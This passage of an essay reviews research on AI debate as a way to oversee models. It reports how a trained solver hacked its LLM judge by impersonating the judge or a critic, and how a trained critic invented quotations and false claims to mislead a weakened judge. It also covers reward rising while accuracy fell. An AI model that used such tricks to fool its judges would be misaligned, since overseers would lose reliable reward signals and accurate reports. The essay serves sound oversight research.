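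The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison where an answer key replaced the judge.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | fell |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | held steady |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only about 2 points, which is 45% of the distance to the answer key. The last column matters more because, without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

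When Alice trained without a critic, she hacked blatantly. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks in which she impersonated the judge or an imaginary Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't develop these habits when she trained against a real Bob, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

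To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in hacking. A second experiment makes it less likely that slower learning explains all of the delay. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Alice hacked this judge very quickly without a critic and more slowly with one. Adding a round in which she answered Bob's criticism protected the judge better still, and her accuracy nearly matched what she had reached with one criticism and the stronger judge.

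When the researchers showed the judge two of Alice's solutions and asked it to pick the better one, she learned to hack it faster than in ordinary RLAIF, so giving the judge something to compare was not enough to prevent hacking.

### Truth first, tricks later

The DeepMind researchers also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. But training rewarded Alice only for convincing the judge, and it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Its peak accuracy was similar to that without the instruction. Apparently, finding the right answer was an easier way to win than defending a wrong one.

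This is the study's best support for debate's premise, but the critic can't take all the credit, because Alice also abandoned the instruction when she had no opponent. She then went on to hack the judge. Demski had hoped that debaters would learn honesty early and never become good enough at lying to give it up. Here the first half of that hope came true with or without a critic, while the second half failed without one. (An instruction to be wrong is also a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge. A tendency to deceive that a model had acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove.)

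Tricks may catch up with truthful arguments during training, because a trick that fools the judge on one problem will probably fool it on the next, whereas knowing how to solve a geometry problem doesn't help much with probability. The researchers saw signs of this when they trained models on a fifth of the problems. Models that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, but models that learned from the judge earned almost as much reward on new problems as on familiar ones. The researchers concluded that convincing a judge is easier to generalise than doing mathematics correctly.

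### What the critic learned

Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions and point out only errors that mattered. Early in training he often conceded, but conceding lowered his reward, and by the end he rarely did. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which convinced the judge. He also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, though this rarely won him a majority of the votes. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims.

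These debates all had a word limit. In preliminary experiments without one, Bob's criticisms grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words solved the problem but gave Bob less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restricts them. Trained debaters have learned to exploit their judges in other experiments as well.

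So learning to persuade the judge was quick when any means were allowed, but slow when the verdict had to be correct. In a further test, the researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. He learned to do well when they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

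Of the three difficulties in refuting a claim, this result points to stating the flaw and getting the judge to accept it. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict or too inconsistent to learn from. But Bob might also have detected that an answer was wrong without identifying which step was wrong, as in the dam example. His task also included defending Alice when she was right, so the test doesn't isolate the difficulty of refuting a falsehood.

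### Does it matter if the critic lies?

In a separate post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say the method still works as intended if Bob lies. They plan to keep only Alice's first answer after training, so only that answer has to be true. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, although a prosecutor would be a closer comparison.

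This gives up part of what Irving and colleagues hoped for, that both debaters would tell the truth. It also means that correct solutions don't need to win. Suppose that without a critic, a correct solution gets seven of the judge's eight votes and a wrong one gets six, and that Bob's bluffing reduces these to three and one. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution beats a wrong one by two votes instead of one. Reinforcement learning typically strengthens the attempts that score better, so Alice has more incentive to be right. Something like this may have happened with the weakened judge, since Alice's accuracy rose even though Bob regularly misled it.

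For training, it may be enough that a true answer survives dishonest criticism more often than a false answer survives any criticism. This requirement is weaker than debate's premise, but it would fail if Bob became so good at bluffing that no answer got any votes. That is roughly what happened when he could write as much as he liked.

### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tests a form of debate in which the critic has no incentive to attack a correct answer. One model proposes an answer, a copy of it acts as the critic and decides whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model from the same developer labels the answer right or wrong. The researchers did not train any models. They measured how accurate the labels were, because a training run would use such labels as its reward.

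The first version covered programming problems and logic puzzles, and debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models. In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported three more pairings on mathematics, two of which improved, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The table shows the judges' scores when they saw the answer alone, the answer with its proposer's defence, or a debate. Each score is the average of a measure for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything does badly. A perfect score is 1.

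| Task | Debater | Judge | Answer alone | With defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
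| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in the first five rows. In the fifth, though, the judge did just as well with the answer alone. Hearing the proposer's defence had made the judge perform worse, and adding the critic only restored its performance.

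Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. In the May study, the researchers found that this required a critic that was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it read the answer alone, and a judge that checked the critic's claims. The successful judges usually did check them. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict on code, it had checked the answer for itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, so having a critic seems to have made it check less for itself.

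Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, or how often it judged answers correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop occurs because the questions critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges simply adopting the critic's better-informed opinion.

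That works well as long as the critic is trying to be right. In the comments, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use honest criticism, but not what would happen if training rewarded the critic for winning. Bob's bluffing suggests that a judge this trusting would be easy to exploit.

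### Whether strength helps the truth

If debaters get better at refuting lies faster than they get better at lying, the truth should do better as debaters improve. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges' accuracy did rise as debaters improved, in debates about texts the judges couldn't see.

The pattern was weaker on other questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine sets of questions and found that debate gave no consistent benefit on those without a hidden text, which covered mathematics, code, logic and science. The models are now old, and the gains on code and logic in 2026 show that debate can help without a hidden text. But both results fit the idea that debate can help only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. A hidden text guarantees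 that they do, but otherwise they have to be better than the judge at the task.

Kenton and colleagues also gave each debater two ratings, like those of chess players, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the right answer. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, this advantage grew slightly as debaters became stronger overall, but on the other questions there was no clear trend.

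The truthful debater's advantage may not last. Developers had already trained these models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues point out that this may have made them poor liars. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the pattern its title describes. If the truth wins partly because models are bad at arguing for what they don't believe, training them to win could remove that handicap. By the end of training, the instruction to be honest had no visible effect on Bob.

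The critic may not even need to improve. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each of 28 questions, with 50 criticisms of each solution, and selecting the ones that did best with a weaker judge. When the researchers selected solutions to programming problems by the judge's opinion alone, the winners convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this. Selecting the most effective criticisms made no clear difference to accuracy.

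The DeepMind experiments suggest the opposite, since critics that didn't train alongside Alice were no better than no critic. Those experiments were preliminary, and Arcadia Alignment's sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critics. The question matters because debate assumes that the liar's opponent improves as the liar does. If a fixed critic works just as well, the benefit seen so far comes from having any critic, and nobody has yet tested what happens when the liar becomes too skilled for a fixed one.

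The longest study of two debaters improving together is also inconclusive. In the DeepMind training, both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through, when accuracy was still below the level reached with the answer key. Alice fooled the judge sooner when it was weakened, so a widening gap between debaters and judge probably makes matters worse, though extra rounds may partly compensate.

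### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, code and puzzles, because researchers need known answers to check whether training worked. These subjects also make the judge's job easier. The DeepMind judge could solve two thirds of the problems unaided, so it could often test Bob's claims by doing the calculation itself. The solutions were short, which left little room for obfuscated arguments.

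Bob's quibbles seldom won a majority because a competition problem usually has one sensible reading. They might succeed more often in other fields. If Alice had designed a medical experiment, Bob could always have found something true to say against it, such as that the sample could be larger or the patients more varied. The judge would have to decide how much each objection matters, and no calculation would settle it. People found that kind of weighing difficult in the detective stories, where both sides accepted the facts.

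In one respect, mathematics may be harder to judge than an experiment. The DeepMind judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and finding a bad step doesn't settle that, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. A judge who found an error might still need to solve the problem, whereas a serious flaw in an experiment's design is often enough to reject it.

The choice of judge adds another uncertainty. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped the kind of judge used in these training studies. Yet the DeepMind researchers expect AI models to do most of the judging in future, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of words or symbols, too much for a person to read quickly. People would write the rules and audit the results.

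Auditing is hardest on questions with no agreed answer, which is where debate would be most useful. The DeepMind researchers propose training small models with a weaker judge, then checking them with a much stronger judge that takes no part in the training. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it would miss any mistake that both judges make.
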